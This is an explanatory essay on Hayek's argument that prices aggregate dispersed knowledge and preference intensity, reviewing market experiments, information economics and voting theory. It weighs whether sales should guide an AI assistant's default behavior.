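# Prices as Aggregators of Dispersed Knowledge and Preference Intensity

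## What did Hayek say prices do, and why would it matter for AI?

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist and political philosopher whose best-known argument concerns prices. He held that the knowledge an economy runs on is spread among millions of people and that no central body could ever collect it, but that market prices condense enough of it for strangers to coordinate their plans. A related argument is that what people pay shows how strongly they want things, which votes and surveys miss. Every company building artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how its systems should behave toward users, and both arguments bear on that decision.

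A company might sell an AI assistant by subscription to users who paste in essays, business plans and computer code and ask for an opinion. A few users say how harsh they want the assistant to be, but the rest don't, so the company must choose a default. The assistant could bluntly tell a first-time novelist that the opening chapter is dull, or it could gently praise the dialogue and then suggest starting a little later in the story.

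For guidance, the company can ask its users to vote, survey them, count the ratings they leave under each answer, or sell both versions of the assistant and see which earns more.

A *price* is what a buyer pays for one unit of a good, such as $20 for a month of the assistant. *Revenue* is price multiplied by units sold, so 50,000 subscribers at $20 bring in $1 million a month. Economists use *demand* to mean the quantity buyers would take at each possible price, for example 50,000 subscriptions at $20 but only 30,000 at $30. Companies use the word more loosely to mean whatever they can learn from customers' behavior about what customers want. Purchases, cancellations, usage, return visits and ratings are all *demand signals* in this sense.

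*Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up to get something, and it usually differs from the price. A lawyer who would pay $200 a month for the assistant and a student who would cancel at $21 both pay $20, so they add the same amount to revenue. *Ability to pay*, the money a person has available, limits and influences willingness to pay. *Preference intensity* is how strongly a person wants one outcome over another. Two users may both prefer blunt criticism, one because it is quicker to read, the other because an editor will reject her manuscript unless she finds its faults first. They would vote the same way on a ballot that offered only "blunt" or "gentle".

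Finally, a *stated preference* is one that people report when asked, and a *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from their choices. A user who ticks "give me honest criticism" on a survey has stated a preference for bluntness. If he cancels his subscription the week after he gets honest criticism, the company may infer that he dislikes bluntness, though it has to guess why he left.

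### A problem of knowledge

Hayek (1945) began *The Use of Knowledge in Society* with a problem that economists had already solved. If one mind knew every resource, technique and preference in a society, finding the best use of the resources would be pure logic. The mathematical solution is that the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods must be the same in all their uses. That rate is the amount of one good that can replace a little of the other without loss.

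A small example shows why the rates must match. One kilogram of tin does the work of three kilograms of copper in factory A, but of only one in factory B. If B sends A a kilogram of tin in return for two kilograms of copper, each factory gains the equivalent of one kilogram of copper. An all-knowing planner would keep making such swaps until the rates were equal everywhere and no further swap could gain anything.

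Hayek wrote that society does not face this problem, because no single person has the data that economists' models take as given. Those facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals. *Dispersed knowledge* means facts about particular circumstances that many separate people hold and nobody ever gathers in one place. It includes knowledge of ends as well as means, since only the individuals themselves know how much their various purposes matter to them.

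Hayek counted everyone who decides how to use resources as a planner. He thought the dispute in the 1940s was about who should plan: one authority for the whole economy, or many people each planning for themselves, which is what he meant by competition. (He placed monopoly, where an organized industry plans for its whole field, between the two.) The better system would be the one that made fuller use of the knowledge people already had. So the comparison was between bringing all the scattered knowledge to a central authority and giving individuals whatever extra knowledge they need to fit their plans to everyone else's. An AI company that picks one default for all its users is a central planner on a small scale.

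Much then depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. But he thought his contemporaries had forgotten how much useful knowledge concerns the particular circumstances of time and place. Somebody knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, or of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. A shipper makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent by knowing which houses have just come on the market. This knowledge isn't scientific, and most of it quickly goes out of date. Nearly everyone has some of it that nobody else has, and others benefit from it only if the person who has it makes the decision or willingly takes part in it. In the assistant's case, a psychologist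 may know how people in general take criticism, but only the user knows that the draft is due at nine tomorrow morning and that there is no time left to rewrite it.

Hayek thought that people undervalued this knowledge because they gave too little weight to change. If everything went as expected, a planner could draw up one good scheme and never need another. He argued from business experience that keeping costs from creeping up takes constant work, and that two managers with the same equipment can end up with very different costs. Many people supposed instead that production was more or less mechanical once the factory was built. He attributed the steadiness of national totals from year to year to people's constant adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver, rather than to random ups and downs cancelling out.

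Hayek argued that statistics cannot convey knowledge of time and place to a central authority. Whoever compiles a statistic has to treat unlike things as alike, ignoring differences, such as location and quality, that a particular decision may depend on. An average satisfaction score of 4.1 out of 5 on a survey or dashboard would lump together the novelist, the writer with the nine o'clock deadline and a programmer who only wanted a bug found. Hayek concluded that a planner working from statistics must find some way to leave decisions that depend on such details to the "man on the spot".

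### Tin

Leaving decisions to the people on the spot solves only half of the problem. They know their own surroundings, but almost anything that happens in the world might affect what they should do, so the other half is working out how much they need to know about events elsewhere.

Hayek argued that a manufacturer needs very little information to make decisions, and hardly any of it about causes. The manufacturer does not need to know why more screws of one size than another are in demand this month, or why paper bags have become easier to get than canvas ones, only how much harder or easier each thing has become to obtain compared with the other things the manufacturer uses or makes.

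Hayek returned to the all-knowing planner for an analogy. Even a single mind with complete data for a small economy would not rethink every connection between ends and means each time something changed. It would attach a number, which Hayek called a rate of equivalence, to each scarce resource. This number cannot come from any property of the resource itself, such as its weight or hardness, because it reflects how much the resource matters given everything else people could do with it. Using these rates, the planner could adjust one quantity at a time without surveying the whole economy. In a society where no such mind exists, prices can play the same role among many people that these rates would play within one mind.

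Hayek's example was tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. Hayek thought it very significant that it makes no difference to users of tin which of the two has happened. The few people who learn of the event directly either buy tin for the new use, drawing supplies away from older uses, or look for new suppliers to replace the lost source. Either way the price rises. A cannery owner who hasn't heard about the event sees that tin costs more, and uses less of it or switches to another material. Demand for that material rises, so its other users economize too, and some of them move to substitutes for the substitute. Makers of things that contain tin also adjust, as do their suppliers. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, although nobody has ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

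Each person in this story sees only a small part of the market, but the parts overlap, and enough of the relevant information passes from one person to the next through intermediaries. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network in which producers watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials. He was most impressed by its economy of knowledge, or "how little the individual participants need to know" to act rightly. The Santa Fe Institute Press commentary *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* adds that a price also gives people a reason to act on the information it conveys. Ignoring the higher price of tin would cost the cannery money, whereas a bulletin announcing a shortage would only inform it.

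Hayek acknowledged that the price system works less well as prices grow more rigid, although other terms of a contract may still change when the quoted price does not. He also thought the adjustments were probably never perfect in the economist's sense. He called the result a "marvel", a word he said he chose to shock readers out of their complacency, but he claimed only that people "move in the right direction".

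### The quarrel over socialist planning

The essay came out of a 25-year-old argument, which *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) traces to a 1920 article by Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist. Mises allowed that a socialist state might keep money and shops for consumer goods. But he argued that where nobody privately owns factories, machines or raw materials, nobody exchanges them, so they have no real prices. Without prices, as the Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* summarizes the argument, planners have no method for finding the most effective way to combine these resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives the example of a planner who receives requests for wire and for jewelry, and must decide whether to make the wire out of copper or platinum. Engineers can say that both conduct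 electricity, but to see that platinum wire would be a waste, the planner must know what else people would have done with the platinum.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 with a scheme he called market socialism. According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, the government owns the major industries under this scheme, and a central planning board adjusts their prices until supply and demand balance. The board could work by trial and error, lowering a price when stocks piled up and raising it when they ran down. It would not have to collect everything that Mises had said it never could.

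Lange had conceded that planners need prices, and by 1940 the debate had narrowed. Hayek's *Socialist Calculation* (1940) treated two older ideas as no longer under debate: doing without values and reckoning in physical units such as energy, and having the planning authority calculate the values that competition would otherwise settle. The remaining question was whether officials who adjust prices can do as well as buyers and sellers who adjust prices themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws Hayek's answer from his 1945 essay. Buyers and sellers are the first, and often the only, people to know that something has changed. When a planner resets prices at intervals, the prices reflect less of that knowledge and reflect it later.

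At the end of the essay, Hayek criticized a claim by Joseph Schumpeter, an economist not inclined toward planning, that consumers, in valuing consumer goods, also value the means of producing them. If that were so, a planner who knew what consumers wanted could work out the value of every machine. Hayek replied that one fact implies another only to someone who knows all the premises. The value of a machine also depends on the supply of everything needed to make and run it, which no consumer knows. An economist can show that the facts together determine a single best answer, but Hayek thought economics had to explain how people who each know only some of those facts arrive at it.

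### Competition as discovery

In 1945 Hayek mostly wrote as though the useful facts were already in somebody's head and only had to reach the right people. He went further in a 1968 lecture, *Der Wettbewerb als Entdeckungsverfahren*, which Marcellus Snow translated in 2002 as "Competition as a Discovery Procedure". He argued that economic competition, like a race or an examination, makes sense because people do not know the result in advance, and that it brings out facts that would otherwise stay unknown, or at least unused.

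Hayek argued that competition has to find out which things count as goods and how scarce or valuable they are, and he complained that textbook theory instead starts from a given stock of scarce goods. The relevant knowledge is often an ability to spot opportunities, which people could not write down for a government office and can use only once the market has shown them which goods others want, "and how urgently". On this view, asking people could not have settled whether they would pay for harsh criticism from a machine, so a company had to put it on sale to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes a step beyond Hayek's own words and reads him as holding that there is no fact about the right price until people trade.

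Hayek acknowledged that competition works by disappointing people. It shows which plans were mistaken, and the people who made them lose money through no moral fault of their own. It is also hard to test how well competition uncovers facts, because an observer would have to know the facts beforehand, and then nobody would need competition to find them. Hayek thought observers would learn little from artificial markets in which they already knew everything, though economists have since run many such markets in laboratories. He relied instead on historical evidence, comparing societies that used competition with those that did not.

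### What Hayek did not claim

All of this concerns coordination. Hayek never says in the 1945 essay that prices measure welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. In his example, the users of tin learn that others have a more profitable use for it, but not whether that use does more good.

Hayek's defenders insist on the same reading. A contributor to the online forum Liberty Matters (2017) argues that critics who point to market failure misunderstand his case. In this reading, Hayek valued markets because they coordinate people over time and uncover new knowledge, and he did not judge them by how efficiently they use fixed means for fixed ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats mutually satisfying coordination as the achievement itself, which doesn't have to serve any further goal.

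Hayek (1982) made this point most plainly in the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, first published in 1976, where he objected even to calling the market an "economy". A household or a firm is an economy in the strict sense, because somebody allocates its means among its ends according to their importance. A market contains countless such economies, each with its own ends, and he coined the word "catallaxy" for the order that arises among them. The members of a catallaxy share no single ranking of purposes, so the market cannot ensure "that the more important comes before the less important".

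He was just as firm that nothing has a "value to society". A man who sells matches to millions may earn $200,000 a year, while another who gives great wisdom or exquisite pleasure to a few thousand people earns $20,000. Hayek thought it misleading to conclude that society values the match seller more. The match seller collects a larger total from more people, and there is no common measure for comparing how much the two groups of buyers value what they get. Someone who buys both bread and coffee will buy each until the relative value to her of the last units roughly matches their relative prices. But if only men buy one article and only women buy another, the ratio of the two prices does not match the relative value of the articles to anyone.

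The same book takes up an objection that Hayek said people had raised countless times. Judging the importance of different demands by the prices people offer is circular, because the strength of those demands depends on how incomes are distributed, and the market itself distributes incomes. Hayek accepted this. Many writers had concluded that society needs some other scale of importance by which to judge the market. Hayek concluded instead that nobody should judge the market by how well it satisfies a scale of ends. He thought policy should aim to improve the chances of any person picked at random to pursue purposes that the policymaker does not know.

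Hayek claimed that competition brings an economy near the frontier of what it can produce, where nobody can have more of one thing without somebody having less of something else. One point on the frontier might have plentiful medicine and few yachts, and another the reverse. Hayek held that without an agreed ranking of needs, there is no way to say which output is larger. In the 1968 lecture he conceded that the market yields less than a society could produce if someone could gather all its knowledge in one place and enter it into a computer. He thought the fair comparison was with other methods that people actually have.

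Hayek thought that a seller's earnings reflect what the service is worth to those who receive it, or more exactly, to the last buyer the supply can satisfy. All the other buyers would have been willing to pay more. He also thought that prices properly guide action. A manufacturer who has never heard of Jones makes shoes because traders will buy them, and the traders buy them because thousands of people like Jones will. By following the gain he can see, the manufacturer meets the needs of people he doesn't know.

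### The argument for AI

An AI company is in much the same position with its users as the shoe manufacturer is with Jones. It may have millions of customers and know almost nothing about any one of them. It doesn't have a complete picture of itself either. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) applies Hayek's 1945 essay to the inside of software firms, where developers know how a program behaves and managers know who will use it and under what conditions. A developer may know, for instance, that a program keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but see this only as a technical trade-off. Gogoll argues that judging whether a design is ethical usually takes both kinds of knowledge, and that firms have nothing like a price system to bring the two together. But a company does seem to have something like a price system for learning what customers want, because it has sales.

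The case for using sales as a guide to AI behavior draws its claims about knowledge from Hayek and its claim about intensity from the idea of willingness to pay. Hayek touched on that idea when he noted that most buyers pay less than they were prepared to, and he wrote in 1945 and 1968 about how urgently people want things. In the 1976 volume, though, he denied that the values different groups of buyers place on different services have a common measure. The combined argument, applied to the company that must choose how blunt its assistant should be, runs as follows.

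1. **The relevant knowledge is dispersed.** How an assistant ought to criticize a piece of work depends on what the work is for, how much time is left, how the user takes criticism and what a mistake would cost. Users hold these facts separately, and no developer could gather them.
2. **Spending conveys this knowledge.** Each user decides whether the assistant is worth its price in light of circumstances that only the user knows. When the company adds up subscriptions and cancellations, it responds to all those circumstances without learning what they are, as the cannery responds to an event in the tin trade that it has never heard of.
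3. **Spending also conveys preference intensity.** A novelist who would pay an extra $50 a month for harsh notes wants them badly. A hobbyist who would pay $1 for soft ones has only a mild wish, and the sums show the difference.
4. **Votes and surveys convey less.** The novelist and the hobbyist cast one vote each. On a survey both can tick "strongly prefer", which costs them nothing, and neither has to weigh the assistant's tone against anything else that money could buy.
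5. **So developers should follow revenue and demand.** If the blunt assistant earns more than the gentle one, the company should make bluntness the default, and it should settle other questions about how its AI systems behave in the same way.

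## When do markets gather what scattered people know?

Hayek based his case for competition on history, but economists can also set up small markets, control what each trader knows and measure how well the trading turns out. Their experiments study two tasks. In *matching*, buyers and sellers each know what a good is worth to them, and the market has to bring the right ones together. In *pooling*, people hold separate clues about a fact that is the same for everyone, such as whether there is oil under a field, and the price has to combine the clues.

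An AI company has to match users with the kind of help they want and pool their evidence about what kind of help works. A novelist knows whether she wants blunt criticism, but each user has only a little evidence about whether blunt criticism leads to better second drafts. Markets have a strong record at matching, but they have been much less reliable at pooling.

### Matching buyers with sellers

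To measure how well a market performs, an economist has to know what each person would gain from each possible trade, which nobody can observe in an ordinary shop. Experimenters solve this with *induced values*. They give a buyer a card showing, say, $10, and promise to pay her $10 if she obtains a unit of an unnamed good, so her gain is $10 minus the price she pays. A seller's card shows his cost of supplying a unit, and he keeps whatever he receives above that. Traders see only their own cards, but the experimenter knows them all and can calculate the largest total gain that trading could produce. *Efficiency* is the share of that total that the traders achieve.

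Suppose three buyers have values of $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers have costs of $3, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest, at $10, when the $10 and $8 buyers buy from the $3 and $5 sellers. At any single price between $5 and $8, exactly those four people want to trade. But if the $10 buyer meets the $9 seller, the $8 buyer meets the $5 seller and the $4 buyer meets the $3 seller, all three pairs can trade and be better off, but their total gain is only $5, for an efficiency of 50%.

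How well a market gathers scattered knowledge depends heavily on how traders meet. In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin had participants meet at random and haggle in pairs. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (Gjerstad and Shachat) recounts that prices jumped about and the traders captured only a fraction of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith replaced the haggling with a *double auction*, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices at any time, everyone hears them, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Prices quickly approached the level at which supply equals demand, and the traders captured nearly all the gains. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a typical case from Sunder's classroom in 1989. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' trades soon settled in the low eighties,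 although none of them knew the overall supply or demand.

Smith (1991), in *Markets as Economizers of Information*, an essay first published in 1982, complained that economists had plenty of theories and few ways of choosing among them by evidence. He turned Hayek's 1945 essay into a claim that an experiment could contradict, and called it the *Hayek hypothesis*: markets realize most gains from trade even when each trader knows only their own values or costs. Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht (2022), in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, list five conditions under which it should hold:

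- there are only a few traders;
- the traders set the prices themselves;
- they know very little about the market beyond their own preferences;
- their expectations may be mistaken;
- nobody organizes the market from the center.

One standard theory assumed so many traders that none could affect the price. Another allowed a handful of traders but assumed they knew everybody's supply and demand. Smith reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that markets did well even when neither assumption held. Hayek never said how large a share of the possible gains from trade he expected markets to achieve. Experimenters informally count 90% as large, a threshold that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues admit is arbitrary.

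Smith also asked whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. The best evidence that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review comes from John List, an economist who ran markets on the floor of sports memorabilia conventions. He recruited 12 professional dealers as sellers and 12 visitors as buyers, and gave each seller a private cost and each buyer a private value for an identical good. In his basic version, the best outcome was for seven buyers to trade with seven sellers. Buyers walked between the dealers' tables and bargained within earshot of one another, as they normally would at a convention, rather than bidding in an auction. Efficiency averaged 90% over 90 sessions, and 95% in the 54 sessions from the third to fifth rounds, when people had had some practice. A similar market at a convention for pin collectors, where most traders were women, did about equally well.

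List repeated the experiment with children under 13, and their efficiency averaged 69%. Practice explains a good part of the gap. Children who had traded collectibles more than 12 times a month for two years reached 89%, and efficiency in the last two rounds across all the children's sessions reached 87%.

The other exceptions are harder to reconcile with Hayek's argument. List and a coauthor let four sellers meet in private to fix prices, then announced the price of each trade either exactly or with a random error added. Efficiency was 86% with exact prices and 91% with the error added, a difference that was only marginally significant. Exact prices apparently let the conspirators catch anyone who undercut the cartel. In another study, inexperienced traders from rural African villages captured less of the gains from trade, and their prices did not settle, even though they used a double auction.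 Experience does not always help. In a small test with one session of each kind, markets where both sides were experienced had the lowest efficiency, at 82%.

List also had buyers make high and low offers to dealers for goods whose quality an inexperienced buyer could not easily judge. Before independent graders entered this market, dealers supplied poor quality whatever the buyer offered. Once grading was available, local dealers, who expected to see their customers again, gave better quality for more money, but visiting dealers still did not. A first-time novelist buying criticism is more like these buyers than the ones who had a value printed on a card, because she may not be able to tell perceptive criticism from bad criticism that sounds confident.

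Experiments with induced values also leave out part of Hayek's argument. He thought that people learn what they value partly by competing and trading, whereas the experimenter fixes every value before trading starts. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues accept this and describe what they test as Smith's interpretation of Hayek. The experiments are good evidence that markets use what people already know about their own wants, but they provide little evidence about whether competition helps people discover those wants.

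### Do the traders or the rules do the work?

Sunder's students later wrote computer programs to trade for them, and wanted to pit these against a program by their teacher. Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line long. As a seller, it asked for a random price between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and its value. It had no memory and was not designed to maximize profit, and its only restriction was that it could not propose a trade at a loss.

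When 12 copies of this program traded with one another, efficiency was about 99%, almost the same as for the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They found several, but fixing them did not change the result, and in 1993 they published it, calling the programs *zero-intelligence* traders. For comparison, they also ran programs that picked prices at random without the ban on losses. Those markets were less efficient, and their prices did not settle (Ladley 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*). Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its rules, whatever the traders' intelligence or motives.

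Gjerstad and Shachat reject this reading. Gode and Sunder had treated the ban on losses as a budget limit imposed by the market, but no market organizer could impose it. An organizer can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have. To stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, the organizer would have to know that value, which is the private knowledge Hayek said nobody could collect. So the ban describes sensible behavior by traders, and the markets failed when Gode and Sunder removed it. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random programs' prices converged. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 among the programs and 1.70 among people.

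The trading rules matter, though. In the original simulations, a program could keep drawing new prices if nobody accepted its first one. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that refusing to trade at a loss is then not enough to make the market efficient. The double auction still outperforms other ways of taking offers one after another.

Traders in these markets needed to know very little, which supports Hayek's point, but it was essential that every trader, human or program, knew exactly what a unit was worth to them. A programmer isn't told what an AI assistant's advice is worth, and if he overestimates it, he can go on paying for something that makes his code worse.

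### Pooling clues about a shared fact

Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, tested whether trading can put together a fact that no trader knows. Participants traded a security that paid its holder a dividend at the end of each period. The dividend depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, the experimenters had drawn. If the state was X, the experimenters told half the traders that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z. No trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together. The traders could learn from one another only through bids, asking prices and trades.

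Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, show how a price could reveal a security's true payoff in the simplest case, where the security pays everyone the same. Suppose it pays 50, 240 or 490 francs (the experiment's play money) with equal probability, and the true payoff is 50.

1. Traders who know it is not 240 are left with 50 or 490, so they value the security at the average, 270.
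2. Traders who know it is not 490 are left with 50 or 240, and value it at 145.
3. If anyone had been in a position to rule out 50, that trader would have valued it at 365.
4. Nobody offers to buy at prices between 270 and 365, so nobody can have ruled out 50.
5. The clues always rule out both of the false figures, so 50 must be the true one, and the price should fall to 50.

If traders used only their own clues, the price would stay near 270, so the experiment can show whether the market pooled those clues.

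Plott and Sunder ran three series of markets, and pooling failed in the one most like ordinary life. In that series, a single security paid different traders different amounts, and nobody knew what it paid anyone else. In one market, it paid some traders 70, 130 or 300 francs in states X, Y and Z respectively, and paid others 230, 90 or 60. A bid of 175 might come from a trader in the first group who had ruled out X, or from one in the second group who had ruled out Z and was hoping for X. Other traders could not tell which, so the bid barely helped them guess the state. In an earlier version of the paper, Plott and Sunder (1983) put average efficiency in this series at 47%.

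Plott and Sunder reported that markets pooled information after either of two changes. They could pay everybody the same dividends, as in the 50, 240 or 490 example, or keep the different dividends but have people trade three separate securities, each paying out in only one state. The Z security is worthless to a trader who knows that the state is not Z, whatever it would have paid him in Z, so when people are eager to sell it, others can guess why. Efficiency in these markets was around 90%. Plott and Sunder suspected that markets pool information when traders can work out the reasons for each other's actions.

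Even these successes have proved hard to repeat. Corgnet and colleagues registered a plan in advance, copied the original procedures closely and collected four times as much data for the two series that had worked. A later version of the study, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020), reports that the replication "largely fails". A new design that combined features of the original markets did pool information reliably. The paper concludes that pooling is fragile and that economists should expect it only in limited circumstances. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) still interpret the laboratory evidence as showing that prices can reveal the truth from diverse and imprecise clues, though they add that how well they do so may depend on the conditions.

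Sales of an AI assistant resemble the series that failed. If subscriptions to the blunt version rise, some users may have found that it improves their work, while others may just enjoy its manner. Each pays the same $20, so the company can't tell from sales why they subscribed. Sales could still match users with the version they want, but they are a poor way to learn whether bluntness makes anyone a better writer.

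### Somebody has to pay for the information

Plott and Sunder gave their traders clues for free. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to spend time or money to find things out. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this limits how much prices can reveal, an argument now known as the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $40 or $60, with equal chances, and a $2 research report reveals which.

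1. Suppose the price already reflects everything in the report, so that it is $60 when the news is good and $40 when it is bad.
2. Then anyone can learn the news for nothing by looking at the price.
3. Someone who buys the report pays $60 for a share worth $60, and has wasted $2.
4. So nobody buys the report.
5. But if nobody has read it, no one's trading can bring the news into the price, which stays at about $50.
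6. Now a single person who read it could buy a $60 share for $50 and make $8 after paying for the report, so it can't be true that nobody buys it either.

Grossman and Stiglitz resolved the contradiction by adding noise. People also trade for reasons unrelated to the news, such as needing cash, so others cannot tell whether a price rise comes from good news or from something else. The price then reveals part of what informed traders know. More people buy information until the advantage it gives them just covers its cost. Prices must stay somewhat wrong, because informed traders recover that cost by profiting from the errors they correct. Corgnet and colleagues cite several experiments in which traders had to buy their clues and prices did stray from the true value.

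The paradox applies to anyone who treats popularity as a sign of quality. Properly testing two AI assistants on one's own work takes days, and choosing the one most people use is easier. If everybody chose that way, the sales figures would contain no information about which assistant was better.

*The Digital Provide* (Jensen 2007) studies sardine fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, who could not find out market prices while at sea. They had time to visit only one beach market a day, and fish would not keep overnight, so they sold almost all their catch at their home beach. At 7:45 a.m. on January 14, 1997, the price at the beach of Badagara was zero, and 11 fishermen were throwing their fish away. Meanwhile, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish from two beaches within 15 kilometers, where sardines cost nearly 10 rupees a kilogram. An average boat could have earned as much as 3,400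 rupees more by going to one of those beaches.

Mobile phone service reached three stretches of this coast at different times between 1997 and 2000, and it covered the fishing grounds. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units every week from 1996 to 2001, so he could compare stretches that had just gained service with those that still lacked it. Before phones, everyone he surveyed sold locally. Afterwards, 30% to 40% of them sold elsewhere on a given day. The spread of prices across beaches, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average price, fell from 60–70% to 15% or less. Waste fell from 5–8% of the catch to nothing. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, and consumer prices fell by 4%. Each change followed the arrival of service in that stretch, while stretches without phones changed little.

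In 1996, the price at every beach reflected local supply and demand, but the people who could act on price differences between beaches had no way to learn about them in time. In Jensen's model, which is also related to the Grossman-Stiglitz argument, fishermen pay for information as long as they expect to recover the cost by exploiting price gaps. Phones initially cost as much as $100, and the owners of the largest boats, who had the most to gain, generally bought them first.

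The Oxford Internet Institute's *Whatever happened to the price of fish?* notes the great influence of Jensen's study and raises the question of how representative its findings are. Jensen's own account gives some reasons for caution. The catch spoils within a day, which makes news about prices unusually valuable, and the fishermen he surveyed said they were free to sell to anyone. In some other fisheries, a buyer lends a fisherman money on condition that he always sells to that buyer, so news of a better price elsewhere would not help him. The study is strong evidence that prices can coordinate strangers when people see them and are free to respond, but it does not show that easier access to information improves every market.

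### When AI agents do the buying

All of these traders acted for themselves, except the random programs, which had exact information about what they were buying for. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask what happens to prices when people hand their shopping to AI agents that have only imperfect information about their wishes. Such agents could make markets work better, since they can compare prices and research products with far less time and effort than a person can. But nobody can specify in advance what they would prefer in every situation, so an agent will sometimes make choices its owner would not have made.

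Some of the harm falls on the owner, who ends up with the wrong goods. Hadfield and Koh warn that the agents' mistakes could also distort prices, so that prices no longer reflect how much people want one thing relative to another. They give two conditions that together would prevent this. The market must be large, so that each consumer has little effect on the price. The agents' mistakes must also be independent of one another and average out to zero, so that one agent's overspending on blunt criticism offsets another's overspending on praise.

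Independence looks like the harder requirement to meet. Human shoppers make mistakes for many separate reasons, but a million agents running on the same model may all make the same mistakes, and adding more agents won't cancel them out. Hadfield and Koh mention agents that systematically favor certain marketplaces, and third parties that manipulate what agents choose. If agents began choosing writing assistants for their owners, a company could see demand for gentle criticism surge because one widely used model favors it. However, Hadfield and Koh also cite work by Dai and Koh showing that agents' mistakes can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

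### Efficiency in dollars

The efficiency scores from the matching experiments add up money. A buyer with a $10 card wants the good more than a buyer with an $8 card only in the sense that the experimenter will pay her $2 more for it. Al-Ubaydli and Boettke (2012), in *Markets as economizers of information*, note that experiments can almost always add up different people's gains because they make financial wealth the objective. Sunder points out that efficiency measures the total gains, not how they are distributed among the participants.

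Suppose one unit is for sale, it costs the seller nothing, and the experimenter happens to give the $10 card to a surgeon and the $8 card to a student who has skipped lunch to save money. The market scores 100% if the surgeon gets the unit and 80% if the student does. The score counts every dollar equally, even though $8 may matter far more to the student than $10 does to the surgeon.

Experimenters also make sure that nobody runs out of money. Plott and Sunder lent each trader enough cash that it could never limit what they bought, and the buyers in Gjerstad and Shachat's formal model can afford every unit at any price up to its value to them. This is sensible in a test of coordination because it keeps differences in wealth from affecting the results. But it also excludes people who want something badly and can't afford it. Ordinary markets include many such people, and their bids understate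 how much they want things.

So an efficiency of 90% or 99% is evidence that markets use dispersed knowledge well, but not that spending shows whether a rich person or a poor person wants something more. Jensen's sardine study has the same limit. He counts a welfare gain when sardines move from a beach where buyers would pay little for one more kilogram to a beach where they would pay a lot. His model assumes that demand is the same at both beaches, so prices differ only because the catches do. If the price were higher at one beach because its buyers were richer, fishermen with phones would still take their sardines there, and he would still calculate a gain.

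## What do votes, ratings and surveys miss about strength of preference?

An efficiency score adds up dollars, which requires assuming that different people's gains can be added. Voting avoids this assumption by counting people, but it leaves out how much each person cares.

Suppose the company asks 100 users which default they want. Sixty slightly prefer gentle criticism, which is worth 1 unit to each. Forty strongly prefer blunt criticism, which is worth 4 units to each. Gentle criticism wins the vote 60 to 40, but a gentle default produces 60 units of value in total, and a blunt default produces 160.

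The totals mean something only if a unit is worth the same to every user, and people's choices can't establish that. A novelist's choices may show that she would give up more for blunt criticism than for faster replies, but not that her wish is stronger than a hobbyist's. If each unit from the users who want gentle criticism were worth three of the other users' units, gentle criticism would win by 180 to 160. Totals also don't show who gets the value. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but many people would choose the first answer because they think it fairer.

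A thumbs-up works like a vote, because a user gives the same one whether an answer saved her career or mildly pleased her. A survey can offer "slightly prefer" and "strongly prefer", but somebody has to convert those words into numbers. If 40 users strongly prefer blunt criticism and 60 slightly prefer the alternative, counting "slightly" as 1 and "strongly" as 2 makes blunt criticism win 80 to 60. Counting them as 2 and 3 produces a tie at 120. The company can't tell from the users' answers which scale is right.

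### Voting and buying

In *Vote et marché*, the French version of one of his articles, the American economist James Buchanan (1954) compares how a person behaves when voting and when buying. He assumed that people know equally well what each option would bring, and found six differences.

1. A buyer knows what she will get. A voter can't know which option will win, so she may not even vote for the one she likes best.
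2. A buyer chooses for herself. A voter knows that she is helping to choose for everyone, and may apply a different standard. Buchanan's example is a man who votes for prohibition while still visiting his bootlegger, and sees no inconsistency.
3. A buyer bears the cost of her decision. Voters share the responsibility and can abstain, so they tend to weigh costs less carefully.
4. A buyer can take a little more of one thing and a little less of another. The options on a ballot usually exclude each other, and a voter can't split her vote. Votes aren't scarce either, because everyone gets a new one for each decision.
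5. A buyer gets what she pays for, while a voter on the losing side must live with a result she opposed. (A product can still disappear if too few people buy it.)
6. Voters have equal power, at least ideally. Buyers don't, because their incomes differ.

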